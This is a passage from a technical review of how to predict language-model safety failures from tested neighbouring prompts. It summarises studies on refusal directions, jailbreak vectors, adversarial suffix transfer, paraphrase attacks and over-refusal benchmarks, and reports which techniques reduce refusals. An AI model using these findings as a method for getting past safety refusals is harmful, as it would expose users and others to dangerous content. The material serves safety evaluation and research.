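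Adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. At high strength, nearly all made three models refuse almost everything, harmful or not. The effects of removing them varied widely. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts that the models stopped refusing after each removal.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From general safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
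| From over-refusals | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Range over all 11 categories | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.0–14.1% |
| From a mixture of all categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction worked far better than any single one, which suggests that the categories share a component that is hard to estimate well from a narrow set of prompts. Joad and colleagues also write that refusals on safety prompts collapsed when they removed the general safety direction, which is hard to reconcile with the first row. Either way, a tester who sees that adding a direction causes refusals learns little about whether the model normally uses it, because adding any of ten other directions would also have caused refusals.

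### Harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues derive a direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. Models mostly refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones, so this comparison can't show whether the direction tracks the harm in the request or the decision to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by studying harmful prompts that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

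Zhao and colleagues read hidden states from Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last template token. At each position, they averaged the states for refused harmful prompts and for answered harmless prompts. They then checked which average was closer to the exceptions, meaning harmful prompts that were answered and harmless prompts that were refused. At the end of the instruction, the exceptions were mostly closer to the average for prompts of the same harmfulness. At the last template token, they were closer to the average for prompts that got the same response. Leaving out the template tokens also lowered the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B refused from 96% to 59%.

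The harmfulness direction, computed at the end of the instruction, had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the refusal direction in Llama 2. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar value, 0.16, for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI.

 

A low cosine is weak evidence by itself, because the two directions come from different tokens, whose hidden states differ in many other ways.

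A further experiment by Zhao and colleagues is more convincing. They appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless prompt, the right answer is "No", a word that can also begin a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction made the model switch to "Certainly", as if the prompt had become harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". Because the two directions had different effects on the same prompts, they can't be two estimates of one feature.

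A tester who can read hidden states could therefore score each prompt for harmfulness and refusal. A high harmfulness score with a low refusal score would suggest a jailbreak failure, and the reverse would suggest an over-refusal. Zhao and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in Llama 2. Harmless prompts that it refused had low harmfulness scores, while many harmful prompts that it answered kept high ones. Jailbreaks that used optimised suffixes or prompt templates mostly lowered the refusal score and often left harmfulness high, whereas persuasive rewording sometimes lowered both. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) likewise found that harmfulness stayed easier to separate than refusal in attacks that ran over several turns.

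### Vectors for different jailbreaks

If jailbreaks that look nothing alike change the same internal feature, a failure under one could help predict failures under another. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) ran an early test of this idea in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They tried 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on four models that are now old: two Vicuna models, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each effective type, they took the hidden state at a middle layer for each request with the jailbreak, subtracted the hidden state for the same request without it, and averaged the differences over requests to get one jailbreak vector.

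The vectors all had positive cosines with one another, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. This includes the vector for optimised gibberish suffixes, which share no readable meaning with role-play or fiction. Some of this similarity might arise because every jailbreak adds text to a plain request, so the cosines alone aren't enough to establish a shared mechanism.

The researchers tested the effect by subtracting a jailbreak vector from the model's hidden states as it responded to 20 successful examples of each jailbreak type. The average success rate across all types, including the vector's own, fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left the rate at 57% to 71%, and sometimes lowered it only by garbling the response. The jailbreak vectors therefore share something that affects refusal.

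It is less clear what jailbreaks have in common. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery proposed that they make the model represent a request as less harmful. Most of the effective ones did lower a harmfulness score, but those that lowered it more were not clearly more effective. The main score was also taken at the token marking the end of the instruction, and Zhao and colleagues later found evidence that hidden states there may mostly reflect refusal rather than harmfulness. Ball and colleagues had anticipated this problem and repeated the analysis using an average over all tokens.

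### Which prompts a suffix transfers to

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) compare similarity and internal features more directly in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. A nonsense suffix that an attacker optimises for one harmful prompt can also work on others. The team studied what predicts this transfer, using 100 harmful prompts and four models. They optimised 100 suffixes per prompt for Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B, and one per prompt for Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B.

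They first tested whether suffixes transfer more often between similar prompts, measuring cosine similarity once with the tested model's own hidden states and once with the text encoder all-mpnet-base. For Qwen and Llama 3.2, the standardised regression coefficients ranged from 0.09 to 0.25. With a single predictor, such a coefficient is a correlation, so similarity accounts for at most about 6% of the variation in transfer. For Vicuna, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied the odds of more transfer by 1.4 to 1.5. For Llama 2, the factor was 1.2 with the text encoder and 0.86 with hidden states, meaning that prompts with more similar hidden states shared slightly fewer successes.

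They then tried to use three internal measurements to predict whether a given suffix works on a given prompt. The prompt's position is its projection onto the refusal direction before the suffix is added. The push is how far the suffix lowers that projection, and the sideways shift is how far it moves the hidden state at right angles to the refusal direction. For example, if a suffix moves a prompt from (10, 0.4) to (13, −0.6), with refusal on the second axis, the push is 1 and the sideways shift is 3.

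The table shows how a one-standard-deviation increase in each measurement, taken alone, multiplies the odds of success. The odds ratios follow from the published coefficients. The last row gives the pseudo-R² for a regression with all three measurements and their interactions. Pseudo-R² is a rough measure of fit, where 0 means no improvement over guessing the average.

| Measurement | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
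|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's position | 0.89 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Push | 3.4 | 0.95 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Sideways shift | 2.6 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Pseudo-R², all three | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The shifts were strong predictors in three of the four models. Position alone was a weak predictor, and in Llama 2 its effect was the opposite of what was expected. For Qwen and Vicuna, it became a strong predictor only when combined with the shifts. This makes sense because a prompt's position and shift together determine where it ends up after the suffix is added.

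The results for similarity and for the internal measurements are only loosely comparable, because similarity was used to predict transfer between pairs of prompts, while the internal measurements were used to predict whether one suffix would succeed on one prompt. For Vicuna, similarity had larger odds ratios than any internal measurement taken alone. The 800,000 prompt-suffix pairs for Qwen are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they reuse the same 10,000 suffixes and at most 100 prompts, so they are far from independent.

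To go beyond correlation, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues altered the prompts and then the suffixes. They first reworded each prompt ten times. Rewordings with a higher projection resisted suffixes better, but the correlation was only −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2. They then changed the optimisation for Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push, and the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting. Favouring a larger sideways shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%, although these rates are based on just 29 and 53 successes. Too strong a preference for either made the suffixes less effective.

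### Distance along the refusal features

These results suggest replacing the full distance between hidden states with the difference in their scores:

d_R(x, y) = |s(x) − s(y)|

With several directions, the tester would score both prompts on each direction and take the Euclidean distance between their lists of scores. In the opening example, the prompts at (10, 0.4) and (1, 0.4) are then at distance 0, and the pair with opposite outcomes is 0.8 apart. The main argument for this distance is that interventions have shown that these directions affect refusal, while no comparable evidence exists for distances from text encoders.

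A single refusal direction ignores the sideways shift, though, and that shift predicted suffix success in all four models. Adding more directions recovers some of the lost information, but nobody knows how many a given model needs.

Full distance between hidden states can also separate harmful answers from refusals when the average distances are similar. *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, a small student project by Xu on Llama 3.2 1B, measured how far harmful responses were from their five nearest neighbours among known refusals and among known harmful answers. The average distances were about equal, at 2.91 and 2.98, but the difference between the two distances ranked harmful answers above refusals with an AUC of 0.96. The test set had only 14 harmful answers against 226 refusals, and the classifier's 88% accuracy was below the 94% from always guessing "refusal". Xu also used the first eight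 tokens of the response, so the result does not show that refusal can be predicted from the prompt alone.

The term "refusal direction" can refer to different directions, depending on which groups of prompts a paper compares. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares refused prompts with all others from BeaverTails. *ALTSTEER* (2026) compares harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers, so harmfulness largely cancels out.

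| Work | Groups compared | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | harmful and harmless | a template token chosen by intervention |
| *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* | refused and not refused | last token in Qwen3 8B, fifth from last in Llama 3.1 8B |
| *ALTSTEER* | refused harmful and answered harmful | last template token |

The direction can be quite stable when it is always computed by comparing harmful and harmless prompts. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, computed directions for Llama 3.1 8B from five sets of such prompts and found an average cosine of 0.94 between them. Joad and colleagues found much lower cosines because they compared different kinds of refusal. A direction computed from ordinary dangerous requests is therefore likely to work for other ordinary dangerous requests, but less likely to work for requests for professional advice or prompts that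 the model refuses for lack of information.

A direction can separate refused from answered prompts without causing refusal. If it tracks topic or wording instead, it will mislead once those change. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, for example, trained a probe, a classifier that reads hidden states, and tested it on prompts written in various encodings. A standard permutation test would have supported claims about fourteen encodings, but a stricter baseline supported only two. The paper also withdrew a result from a transferred probe.

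Choosing directions by intervention guards against this, but it doesn't guarantee good predictions. Adding a whole refusal direction is a much larger change than most rewordings make, and the small correlations in the rewording experiment show that the score may be a poor guide to the effects of such small changes. Alignment with the refusal direction can also mislead when comparing models. Huang and colleagues found a variant of Gemma 3 4B whose hidden states were less aligned with the refusal direction than the official model's, yet it gave harmful answers to 8% of requests, compared with 23% for the official model.

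Most of this evidence also comes from one response per prompt. Arditi and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which can miss occasional failures. To estimate failure probabilities from the score, a tester would have to sample many responses to prompts with different scores and fit a curve to the failure rates.

For now, the refusal score is best used alongside full distance. If two prompts are close overall but one has a much lower refusal score, a passing result on the higher-scoring prompt shouldn't be assumed to hold for the other. Similar scores are weaker evidence that a result holds for both, because the prompts may still differ in a direction nobody has measured.

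## How behaviour varies around a tested prompt

Even if a distance measure captured everything the model responds to, it would help a tester only if failure probability changed slowly with distance. Researchers have tested whether it does by rewording prompts with a known outcome and recording how often the outcome changes. Their results support a weaker claim, that some requests are much riskier than others across many rewordings. Two rewordings of the same request can still get very different responses.

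### Why similar prompts can get different responses

A language model computes its next-token probabilities from the vectors of the prompt's tokens, through a long chain of continuous operations. If someone could move those vectors by a small enough amount, the probabilities would hardly change. This is a weak reason to expect local smoothness, because a continuous function can be very steep. Suppose a prompt's failure probability depends on some internal score s as

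p = 1 / (1 + e^(−50s))

As s rises from −0.1 to 0.1, p rises continuously from 0.7% to 99.3%. Steepness can also build up from layer to layer. If each of 32 layers can multiply the difference between two inputs by up to 1.5, the whole network can multiply it by up to 1.5^32, or about 430,000. Real differences probably grow far less, but continuity alone doesn't guarantee that.

Prompts are also discrete. Changing one word replaces its whole vector, and adding a word shifts every later token by at least one position. Continuity limits only the effect of arbitrarily small changes, so it doesn't limit how much the model's behaviour can differ between two neighbouring prompts. Even if the behaviour varies smoothly with the model's own input vectors, it may not vary smoothly with distance in the text encoder's embedding space.

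Greedy decoding makes the problem worse. Suppose the first token of the response will be either one that begins a refusal, with score z_r, or one that begins an answer, with score z_a. At temperature T, the model begins an answer with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(z_a − z_r)/T))

If a rewording moves the difference z_a − z_r from −0.1 to 0.1, the failure probability rises from 47.5% to 52.5% at temperature 1 and from 27% to 73% at temperature 0.1. Under greedy decoding, it is a step function that jumps from 0 to 100%, so no finite L can hold across the step.

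A small rewording can cause such a flip only when the two leading tokens are close in probability. Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, prove a lower bound on the gap. If the likeliest token has probability p₁, its log-probability exceeds the runner-up's by at least log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)). For p₁ = 0.95 the gap is at least 2.9, so a rewording would have to change the scores a lot to make another token the likeliest. For p₁ = 0.5 or less, the bound guarantees nothing. The proof covers text generation in general. Because a response has many tokens, a model that begins confidently can still reach a near-tie later.

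Near-ties can affect whole evaluations. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) ran two greedy evaluations of the same models with the same recorded settings. One fine-tuned model was 3.0 percentage points less safe than the original in the first evaluation and 5.5 points safer in the second. They based their main results on eight sampled responses per prompt instead. Most of the rewording studies below recorded only one response per prompt, often a greedy one. Two similar prompts that get opposite greedy responses could have failure probabilities of 1% and 99% under ordinary sampling, or 49% and 51%.

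### Rewordings of a known failure

The most informative design starts from a prompt that causes failures and samples every rewording many times. The Aithos Foundation (2026) did this with a scenario from Scheurer and colleagues (2024) that puts a model under pressure to trade on inside information, which the model should refuse to do. The foundation generated 200 rewordings with the same meaning, 50 each that were much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer than the original. It then ran the original and every rewording 100 times on each model.

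Llama 3.3 failed more than 85% of the time on the original prompt and 1% of the time on shorter versions. With 100 runs, the margin of error on 85% is about 7 points, so chance can't explain the difference. Qwen 3 never failed on the much shorter versions but failed about 30% of the time on the slightly shorter ones. Claude Haiku 3, an older model, failed most often on the original and rewordings of similar length, and less often on shorter or longer versions. Llama 2's failure rate rose as the prompt approached the original's length and stayed high for longer versions, so the original did not stand out.

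Claude Sonnet 4 never failed in about 20,000 runs, which puts its average failure rate over these wordings below roughly 0.015% if the runs were independent. One refusal from this model would have correctly predicted all the others, though only for one scenario.

The results for Llama 3.3, like those for the two phrasings of the xenophobia question, are hard to reconcile with a small L. But the foundation grouped its rewordings by length and did not report embedding distances, and length can change a model's behaviour in ways that embedding distance doesn't reflect. A much shorter version may also leave out details that put pressure on the model, which would make it a milder test.

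The foundation suggests that the published prompt entered the newer models' training data and came to trigger the failure it was meant to detect, but it leaves the cause open, and nobody has shown that this happened. If developers had trained on the scenario as an example of what to refuse, the models should have become safer on it. Scheurer and colleagues had also put a canary string in their dataset, a unique code that lets developers find the data and exclude it from training. An unpublished scenario of the same length and structure would be a useful comparison, because contamination could not explain a peak there.

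### Broad regions of failure

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold of Failure* that failures form "attraction basins", extended regions in which many different prompts lead to similar harmful behaviour. If these were regions of an embedding space, a tester who found one failure could expect many more nearby, whereas a failure confined to a narrow peak around one prompt would be a poor guide to other wordings.

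Their map is a grid of 25 by 25 cells. A language model assigns each prompt to a cell by giving it two scores between 0 and 1. The first measures how indirectly the prompt makes its request, from a plain question to a metaphor or hypothetical. The second measures how much authority the user claims, from none to that of an expert or administrator. A search program starts from 100 prompts covering ten kinds of harm, alters them over 15,000 rounds and sends each new prompt to the model under test. Two judge models rate the response for each kind of harm, and the highest rating becomes the prompt's harm score. Each cell keeps only the prompt with the highest harm score so far. A basin is a connected group of cells with harm scores above 0.5.

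| Model | Cells filled | Cells above 0.5 | Share of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% |

Prompts in adjacent cells of this grid need not be close in any embedding. The two scores don't depend on topic, so a blunt question about fraud and a blunt question about self-harm can share a cell. Munshi and colleagues used a text encoder to blend pairs of prompts during the search, but they report no embedding distances between prompts in adjacent cells. Some of these prompts are probably close, because half of the alterations shift a prompt along one of the two axes, and the altered prompt will often land next to the original. Outsiders can't easily measure the distances because the team withheld the stored prompts to avoid helping attackers.

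Keeping the worst prompt in each cell also makes failures look more connected than they are. The search on Llama-3-8B tried about 38 prompts for each cell it filled. If only 5% of prompts failed, scattered at random over the grid, the chance of at least one failure among 38 prompts would be 1 − 0.95^38, or about 86%, so most of the map would still be red. A large red area therefore means that the search could find a failure in almost every combination of style and claimed authority, not that most prompts in the area fail.

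The maps also change sharply in places. On GPT-OSS-20B, failing and safe cells are often adjacent, and Munshi and colleagues note that small changes in a prompt's two scores can flip the outcome. Even Llama-3-8B has thin bands of lower harm at particular levels of claimed authority. These maps and the insider-trading peaks are both compatible with failures that are common across many styles of prompt but irregular from one wording to the next.

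A model that refuses every rewording of one scenario, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, can still fail in many other places. Shorter searches on five other models included Sonnet 4.6, a later model from the same family, which had an average of 85 grid cells above 0.5.

### What a Lipschitz bound can establish

The inequality that defines local smoothness is known as a Lipschitz condition. Munshi and colleagues apply the same condition, with its limit L, to harm scores and argue that no continuous defence can remove a basin. Let f(x) be the harm score of prompt x, and call a prompt safe if its score is below 0.5. A defence D rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. It leaves safe prompts unchanged and increases the distance between any two prompts by a factor of at most K. Then, for an unsafe prompt x,

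f(D(x)) ≥ 0.5 − L · K · dist(x, Z)

where Z is the set of safe prompts. To derive this, take the point z on the edge of the safe set that is nearest to x. Its score is 0.5, and the defence leaves it where it is. The rewritten prompt D(x) therefore lies within K · dist(x, Z) of z, and over that distance the score can fall by at most L times as much.

The inequality is valid under its assumptions, but it is weak. It limits how far below 0.5 the defence can push the score, but does not imply that the score stays above 0.5. It also requires a point on the edge with a score of exactly 0.5, which may not exist because real prompts are discrete. A prompt that scores 0.9 may have a nearest safe neighbour that scores 0.1.

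The measured constants make the bound weaker still. For Llama-3-8B, the team estimated L at 6.75 and K at between 13 and 23 for three defences. With those values, the right-hand side is negative when x is more than 0.003 to 0.006 from the safe set, a distance much smaller than the 0.04 width of a single grid cell. Harm scores can't be negative, so no score beyond that distance could violate the bound. The absence of violations in the team's results is therefore almost no evidence for the theory.

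They also give a condition under which a basin is certain to survive:

G > ℓ(K + 1)

Here G is the margin by which the lowest score in the basin exceeds 0.5, and ℓ is the steepest slope along the path on which the defence moves prompts. If G is 0.375, as estimated, ℓ would have to be below about 0.03, hundreds of times smaller than the estimate of L. The defences did remove some failures. Of the cells above 0.5 before a defence, 76.5% stayed above 0.5 with a filter for unusual text, 70.0% with automatic paraphrasing and 27.3% with a rewriter that follows written safety principles. The share of filled cells above 0.5 remained near 90% throughout, but with the rewriter the search filled only 18.7% of the grid, down from 63.0%.

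The estimate of L matters more for predicting failures than the claim about defences does. With an L of 6.75, the harm score could go from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.15. The estimate comes from sampled pairs, so it is only a lower limit on the true L.

### Rewordings of a known refusal

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on variants of prompts that each model had refused. The 66 base prompts for GPT-4.1 and 65 for GPT-4o asked for things such as ransomware notes and keyloggers. Each base prompt had 25 variants of five kinds, which gave the model a role, changed the amount of detail requested, added limits, made the request hypothetical or made it more abstract. The author labelled the responses by hand and counted partial help as a failure.

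GPT-4.1 refused 94.7% of the variants and GPT-4o refused 95.6%, but 31.8% of the base prompts for GPT-4.1 and 27.7% of those for GPT-4o had at least one failing variant. A tester who saw a model refuse the original prompt and predicted that it would also refuse a randomly chosen variant would have been right about 19 times in 20, but a prediction that it would refuse all 25 variants would have been wrong about 30% of the time.

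The failures clustered around certain requests. If every variant had been equally likely to fail, about 74% of the base prompts for GPT-4.1 and 67% of those for GPT-4o would have had at least one failure among their 25 variants. The observed shares were less than half of that. GPT-4.1's 87 failures came from 21 base prompts, and GPT-4o's 71 came from 18. About one in six variants of those prompts failed. The result for one variant therefore helps predict the results for other variants of the same request.

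It is much less clear whether particular wordings caused the failures. The number of runs equals the number of variants, so each variant got a single response. Suppose one variant in six fails around some base prompt. Every variant might have a failure probability of about 17%, or a sixth of them might always fail while the rest never do. The neighbourhood is smooth in the first case, while in the second the failure probability jumps between variants. One response per variant can't distinguish the two cases, but sampling each variant repeatedly would.

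The design also has no repeat runs of the unchanged base prompts. A prompt that fails occasionally will usually pass a single check, so some of the apparent effects of rewording could be ordinary variation between responses to the same prompt.

The type of content requested made a larger difference than the kind of variant.

| Content requested | GPT-4.1 failures | GPT-4o failures |
|---|---|---|
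| Ransomware text | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Keylogger code | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Other or mixed | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Malware code | 0% | 0% |

The kind of variant was only weakly associated with the outcome (Cramér's V of 0.08 to 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1). The differences by content are large, but they may rest on very few requests. Failure rates of 24% and 16% would result from 6 and 4 failures among the 25 variants of a single base prompt. The author used a statistical model that allows for similar outcomes among variants of the same prompt, but this cannot show that a result holds for ransomware notes in general if only one or two base prompts asked for them. Some variants also asked for a milder version of the content, such as a high-level description, so some apparent failures near refused prompts may be responses to less harmful requests.

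An older, larger experiment includes the missing comparison. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) took 100 harmful questions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and had GPT-4o paraphrase each about 1,000 times. The paraphrasing instructions did not mention jailbreaking. The table shows results at temperature zero for four of the six models, all now well out of date.

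| Model | Questions that failed as written | At least 1 failing paraphrase | At least 10 | At least 100 | Average failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 67% | 38% | 6% | 22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 53% | 24% | 4% | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 68% | 33% | 8% | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 92% | 84% | 69% | 264 |

GPT-4o refused all 100 original questions and about 98% of the paraphrases. But for 67 questions, at least one paraphrase got a harmful answer. As in the later study, the failures were concentrated in some questions. Six questions had at least 100 failures among their 1,000 paraphrases, and 33 had none. If every paraphrase had failed with the average probability of 2.2%, practically every question would have had at least one failure.

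Addepalli and colleagues also sent each original question 100 times at temperature 0.5. On GPT-4o, only 3 of the 100 questions ever got a harmful answer. Ten times as many repeats could be expected to raise this to at most 30, still far below the 67 found with 1,000 paraphrases. The two tests used different temperatures, and the judge may have mislabelled some responses. With 1,000 paraphrases per question, even a very low error rate can produce one false failure. But the gap is probably too large for chance alone, so the wording of these questions did matter.

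Their attempt to screen out chance failures was less successful. In a test at temperature 1, they counted a paraphrase only if it got a harmful answer in at least three of four runs, and 41 of the 100 questions had such a paraphrase on GPT-4. But a paraphrase that gets a harmful answer only 10% of the time still has about a 0.37% chance of meeting that threshold. With 1,000 such paraphrases, the chance that at least one meets it is about 97%. Testers who search this many prompts need to rerun the apparent successes on fresh samples before concluding that those wordings reliably get harmful answers.

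Another experiment used less direct neighbours of each original question. A model without safety training answered the question, and GPT-4o then wrote new questions that would lead to that answer. For 89% of the original questions, at least one of 1,000 new questions made GPT-4o fail. The new questions contain details from the harmful answers, so they are related requests and not always rewordings. With GPT-3.5 as the target, the attack success rate fell as the required cosine similarity to the original question rose, but it was still near 80% at a similarity of 0.7. Some of this fall may occur because a stricter requirement leaves fewer questions to try, and so fewer chances to find a failure.

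GPT-4o answered fewer than 4% of the new questions. The paper's 89% figure for GPT-4o is the share of original questions for which at least one of 1,000 new questions succeeded. The two figures are easy to confuse, and *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, the research organisation FAR.AI's summary of a talk by Addepalli, describes GPT-4 as complying with over 90% of reworded harmful requests.

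More recent open models can be far less stable when the style changes a lot. Latif and colleagues tested 17 model configurations with harmful requests in 20 styles. Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% in the style most effective against it. Qwen3 models fulfilled 97.9% to 99.1% in the most effective style when they reasoned before answering, and 92.6% to 95.3% when they did not. Each figure for the most effective style is the highest of 20 results for that model, so these figures greatly overstate the effect of a typical rewording. Some of the styles are encodings, which leave the request the same but probably move its text embedding a long way. They are better evidence about the limits of a neighbourhood than about how smoothly behaviour varies inside one.

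### Harmless prompts worded like harmful ones

Over-refusals are common where harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. At the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts, refusal probability can change sharply even when failure probability doesn't. A perfect model always refuses "How do I kill a person?" and never refuses "How do I kill a Python process?", so its refusal probability drops from 1 to 0 between two similar prompts, while its failure probability is 0 for both. If a model's refusal probability instead falls gradually from one prompt to the other, some prompts in between must sometimes get the wrong response, either a jailbreak failure or an over-refusal. A well-trained model's refusal probability should therefore change steeply at this boundary.

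*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first widely used test of how behaviour varies around a prompt. It has 25 safe prompts for each of ten types, such as words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence in video games, and 200 unsafe counterparts made by slightly editing the safe ones. People labelled the models' responses.

Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Without the system prompt, the figures were 14% and 16%. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the safe prompts and partly refused 2%. It also refused all but one of the unsafe prompts, so it separated most of these pairs. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals of safe prompts to "lexical overfitting", in which models react too strongly to particular words.

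Refusals depended heavily on the type of prompt. With its system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 96% of the prompts that placed violent words in a safe context, but only 12% of the questions about public figures and places. Almost all of GPT-4's full refusals were to questions about the private details of fictional characters, and it refused 52% of those. Behaviour also varied within a type. Without its system prompt, Llama 2 explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft but refused to help someone beat their partner at checkers. As with jailbreak failures, the type of prompt helped predict the average result but was a poor guide to how a model would respond to a single prompt.

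XSTest has only one or two prompts for each idea, so it can't show how refusals vary around a given prompt. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) collected 2,000 harmless prompts that look risky and wrote five rewordings of each, about 10,000 prompts in total. They kept a rewording only if its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.60 and automatic filters placed it in a middle band of apparent risk. They took one greedy response per prompt and identified refusals by phrases such as "sorry" and "can't". Llama 2 13B refused 62.2% of the prompts, o3 refused 8.2%, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B each refused 4.7%, and Qwen2.5 7B refused 1.9%.

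For each refused prompt, Anonto and colleagues found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered. Some of these pairs had cosine similarities between 0.9 and 1.0, so even with greedy decoding a model can refuse one prompt and answer a near-duplicate. They then scored each refused prompt by how much it differed from its answered neighbours in token vectors, token probabilities and perplexity (how poorly the model predicts the text). They treat a high score as a sign of contradictory refusals. By this measure, 40.9% of Mistral 7B's refusals were severely "confused", compared with 0.4% of Qwen3 8B's, although both models refused equally often.

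This score is computed only from pairs with opposite outcomes, so it doesn't measure smoothness directly. A high score means only that the model rates the two texts as more different. One could equally argue that opposite outcomes are more surprising when the score is low. The share of all pairs at each distance that get opposite responses, with several samples per prompt, would be more useful to a tester. The threshold of 0.60 is also loose, because a rewording that passes it may have changed the request, and harmful and harmless prompts can easily be that similar.

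Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, offer better evidence of a gradual change. They fine-tuned models to refuse a set of harmful requests, then had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each request. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one to open it legally and securely. GPT-4o then reworded these harmless prompts at three levels, each further from the original. The table shows how often two models refused them after fine-tuning on a mixture weighted 20% to harmful examples and 80% to ordinary harmless ones. The last column is for Llama 2 before this fine-tuning.

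| Harmless prompt | Llama 3 variant, tuned | Llama 2, tuned | Llama 2, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 71.4% | 66.9% | 22.2% |
| Level 1: light rewording | 70.6% | 66.1% | 16.6% |
| Level 2: some details dropped | 64.3% | 62.3% | 14.9% |
| Level 3: only the general aim | 45.4% | 31.7% | 3.2% |

Refusals hardly changed with light rewording and fell substantially once the prompt lost most of its details, as local smoothness predicts. But these are averages over many prompts, which can hide flips in both directions. Even before fine-tuning, Llama 2 refused the distant rewordings less often, so part of the decline is probably due to less alarming wording. The levels of rewording come from instructions to GPT-4o, not measured distances.

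Xue and colleagues did measure hidden states in a separate test on general user questions. The questions that a fine-tuned Llama 2 wrongly refused had a higher average cosine similarity to the harmless remnants of its training requests than those it answered. But refusals also spread to prompts that presumably resemble none of the harmful requests. After fine-tuning with about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples in the mixture, the Llama 3 variant refused 95.8% of a set of school maths problems. When the team instead used just 248 harmless examples derived from the harmful requests, the model refused 1.0% of the maths problems, but the rate at which it answered harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

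Training can also increase the difference in a model's behaviour between neighbouring prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training on pairs of prompts that name the same event or institution, where one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to argue for a position. Adding these pairs sharply reduced refusals of the harmless prompts, while refusals of the harmful ones stayed high. After such training, a refusal of one prompt in a pair is no reason to expect a refusal of the other, even if their embeddings are very close.

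## Estimating failure on an untested prompt from its neighbours

The result of one tested prompt is a poor guide to how a model will respond to any one rewording of it. But failures cluster around certain requests, so it makes sense to estimate an untested prompt's failure probability from several neighbours. The simplest method averages the results of the nearest tested prompts, and the most complex trains a classifier on every result so far.

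### Counting and weighting neighbours

To estimate the failure probability of an untested prompt y, a tester can find the k tested prompts nearest to it and average their measured failure rates:

p̂(y) = (1/k) · Σ_i p̂(x_i)

If the three nearest neighbours of an untested prompt y have failure rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0, their average gives an estimate of 0.47 for y. One unusual neighbour can change the estimate a lot when the number of neighbours, k, is small, but a large k brings prompts that have little to do with y into the average.

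Testers who have sampled each prompt only a few times may instead count the share of neighbours that failed at least once. This share is usually higher than the probability of failure on a single sample. If every neighbour fails 10% of the time and the tester samples each one five times, about 41% will fail at least once (1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41).

Another simple rule scores y by its average cosine similarity to the nearest known failures, say the nearest five. This score is not a probability, and it ignores every prompt that passed. A prompt close to five failures gets the same score whether or not fifty refused prompts are just as close. Kadadekar's experiment showed the same weakness in scores based only on closeness to safe examples.

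A kernel-weighted average uses both failures and passes and gives nearer prompts more weight. With a Gaussian kernel of width h, a tested prompt at distance d_i from y gets the weight

w_i = exp(−d_i² / (2h²))

and the estimate is

p̂(y) = Σ_i w_i p̂(x_i) / Σ_i w_i

Suppose the three neighbours above lie at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 from y, and h is 0.2. Their weights are 0.88, 0.61 and 0.04, so the estimate is

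(0.88 × 0.8 + 0.61 × 0.6 + 0.04 × 0) / (0.88 + 0.61 + 0.04) ≈ 0.70

The neighbour that never failed is so far away that it barely affects the estimate. The width h has a large effect. The estimate is 0.80, the nearest neighbour's rate, when h is 0.05, and 0.48, close to the plain average, when h is 1. A tester has to choose h by checking which value best predicts the known results of held-out prompts.

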